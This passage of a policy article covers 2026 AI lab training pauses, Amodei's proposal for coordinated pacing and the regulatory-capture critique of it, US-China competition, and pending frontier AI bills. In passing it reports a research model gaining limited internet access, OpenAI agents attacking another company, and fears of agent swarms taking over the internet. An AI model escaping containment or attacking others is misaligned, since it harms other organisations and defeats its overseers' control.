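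On August 18, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a narrow, two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). According to Nolan, OpenAI later told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The second, broader pause began on September 20, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Work resumed on October 1. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not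 need any outsider to approve these repairs before restarting.

OpenAI therefore does stop when it finds a serious fault, even with competitors close behind. But the two pauses, to fix containment and training procedures, lasted less than four weeks in total. Amodei, by contrast, wants a slower pace even when nothing specific has gone wrong, so that safety research can catch up.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

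This is better evidence of restraint than the 14-day rule, and it came nine months after Anthropic dropped its formal promise to pause. It also weakens the claim that nobody can slow down alone. Investors did not seem to mind. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay. Investors would be more likely to mind a year's delay, since the company has tens of billions of dollars in bills to pay.

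### Do the companies want rules that suit them?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in September by asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). After the November essay, he also called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

The pauses show that Sacks was right about short delays. Long ones are harder, because a company that waits a year while its rivals continue will probably lose its customers and its influence. Rivals could all agree to hold back their products, but American competition law generally forbids such agreements. Amodei was presumably referring to this when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

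The charge of regulatory capture has more support than Amodei admits. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for audits and resident evaluators, while a start-up might not be able to. If every laboratory has to wait the same number of days, the leader also keeps its lead. Amodei presented this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Karpf favored regulation and allowed that Amodei might be sincere, but did not want the industry to police itself.

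Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Companies that write their own rules usually want compliance to protect them from lawsuits, but in the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says it should not. He also says that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does. This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* from earlier in 2026, which accepted that Congress could override state safety laws if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

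OpenAI's lobbying record gives more reason for doubt. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Greg Brockman later helped fund a political group that fought strict state laws on AI. OpenAI may have changed its mind after its agents attacked another company. A fair test is whether OpenAI supports a specific bill that would hurt its interests.

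People with no market share to protect also want rules. In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They also wanted companies to make AI security breaches public.

### Would a slowdown let China overtake?

If American laboratories wait 90 days and Chinese ones don't, the Americans lose up to three months of their lead with each generation of models. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how long the lead is and what happens if China catches up, and people who agree about the dangers of AI still disagree about both.

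Amodei would protect the United States' lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with the Chinese government. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three chip bills that Amodei endorsed. The two countries have also engaged in a little diplomacy. Amodei's essay links to a September White House announcement of a hotline on which they can report AI incidents to each other.

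The two halves of Amodei's plan may work against each other, since China has less reason to accept limits from a country trying to keep it behind. But a government that is behind may welcome an agreement that slows the leader. Bengio's simpler answer is that if nobody knows how to control a self-improving AI, neither country gains an advantage by building one first.

### Where do the bills in Congress stand?

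As of December 4, 2026, three major proposals on frontier AI were pending in Congress. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | A revised version of an earlier bill | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
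| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Concentrates on release, although the Hugging Face attack came from a company's internal tests |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

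The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, because it includes both resident evaluators and a possible speed limit. The MONITOR Act would give the government the clearest veto over a finished product.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that federal AI legislation had largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump's lead in dismissing calls for regulation. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials saw the laboratories' leaders as a growing political liability. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

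Democrats will control the House and the Senate from January 2027 and have promised to act. Trump could veto what they pass, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by early January, when the old Congress ends. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in February 2027, most of its measures would not start until August 2028, almost a year after the end of the period in which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over the internet.
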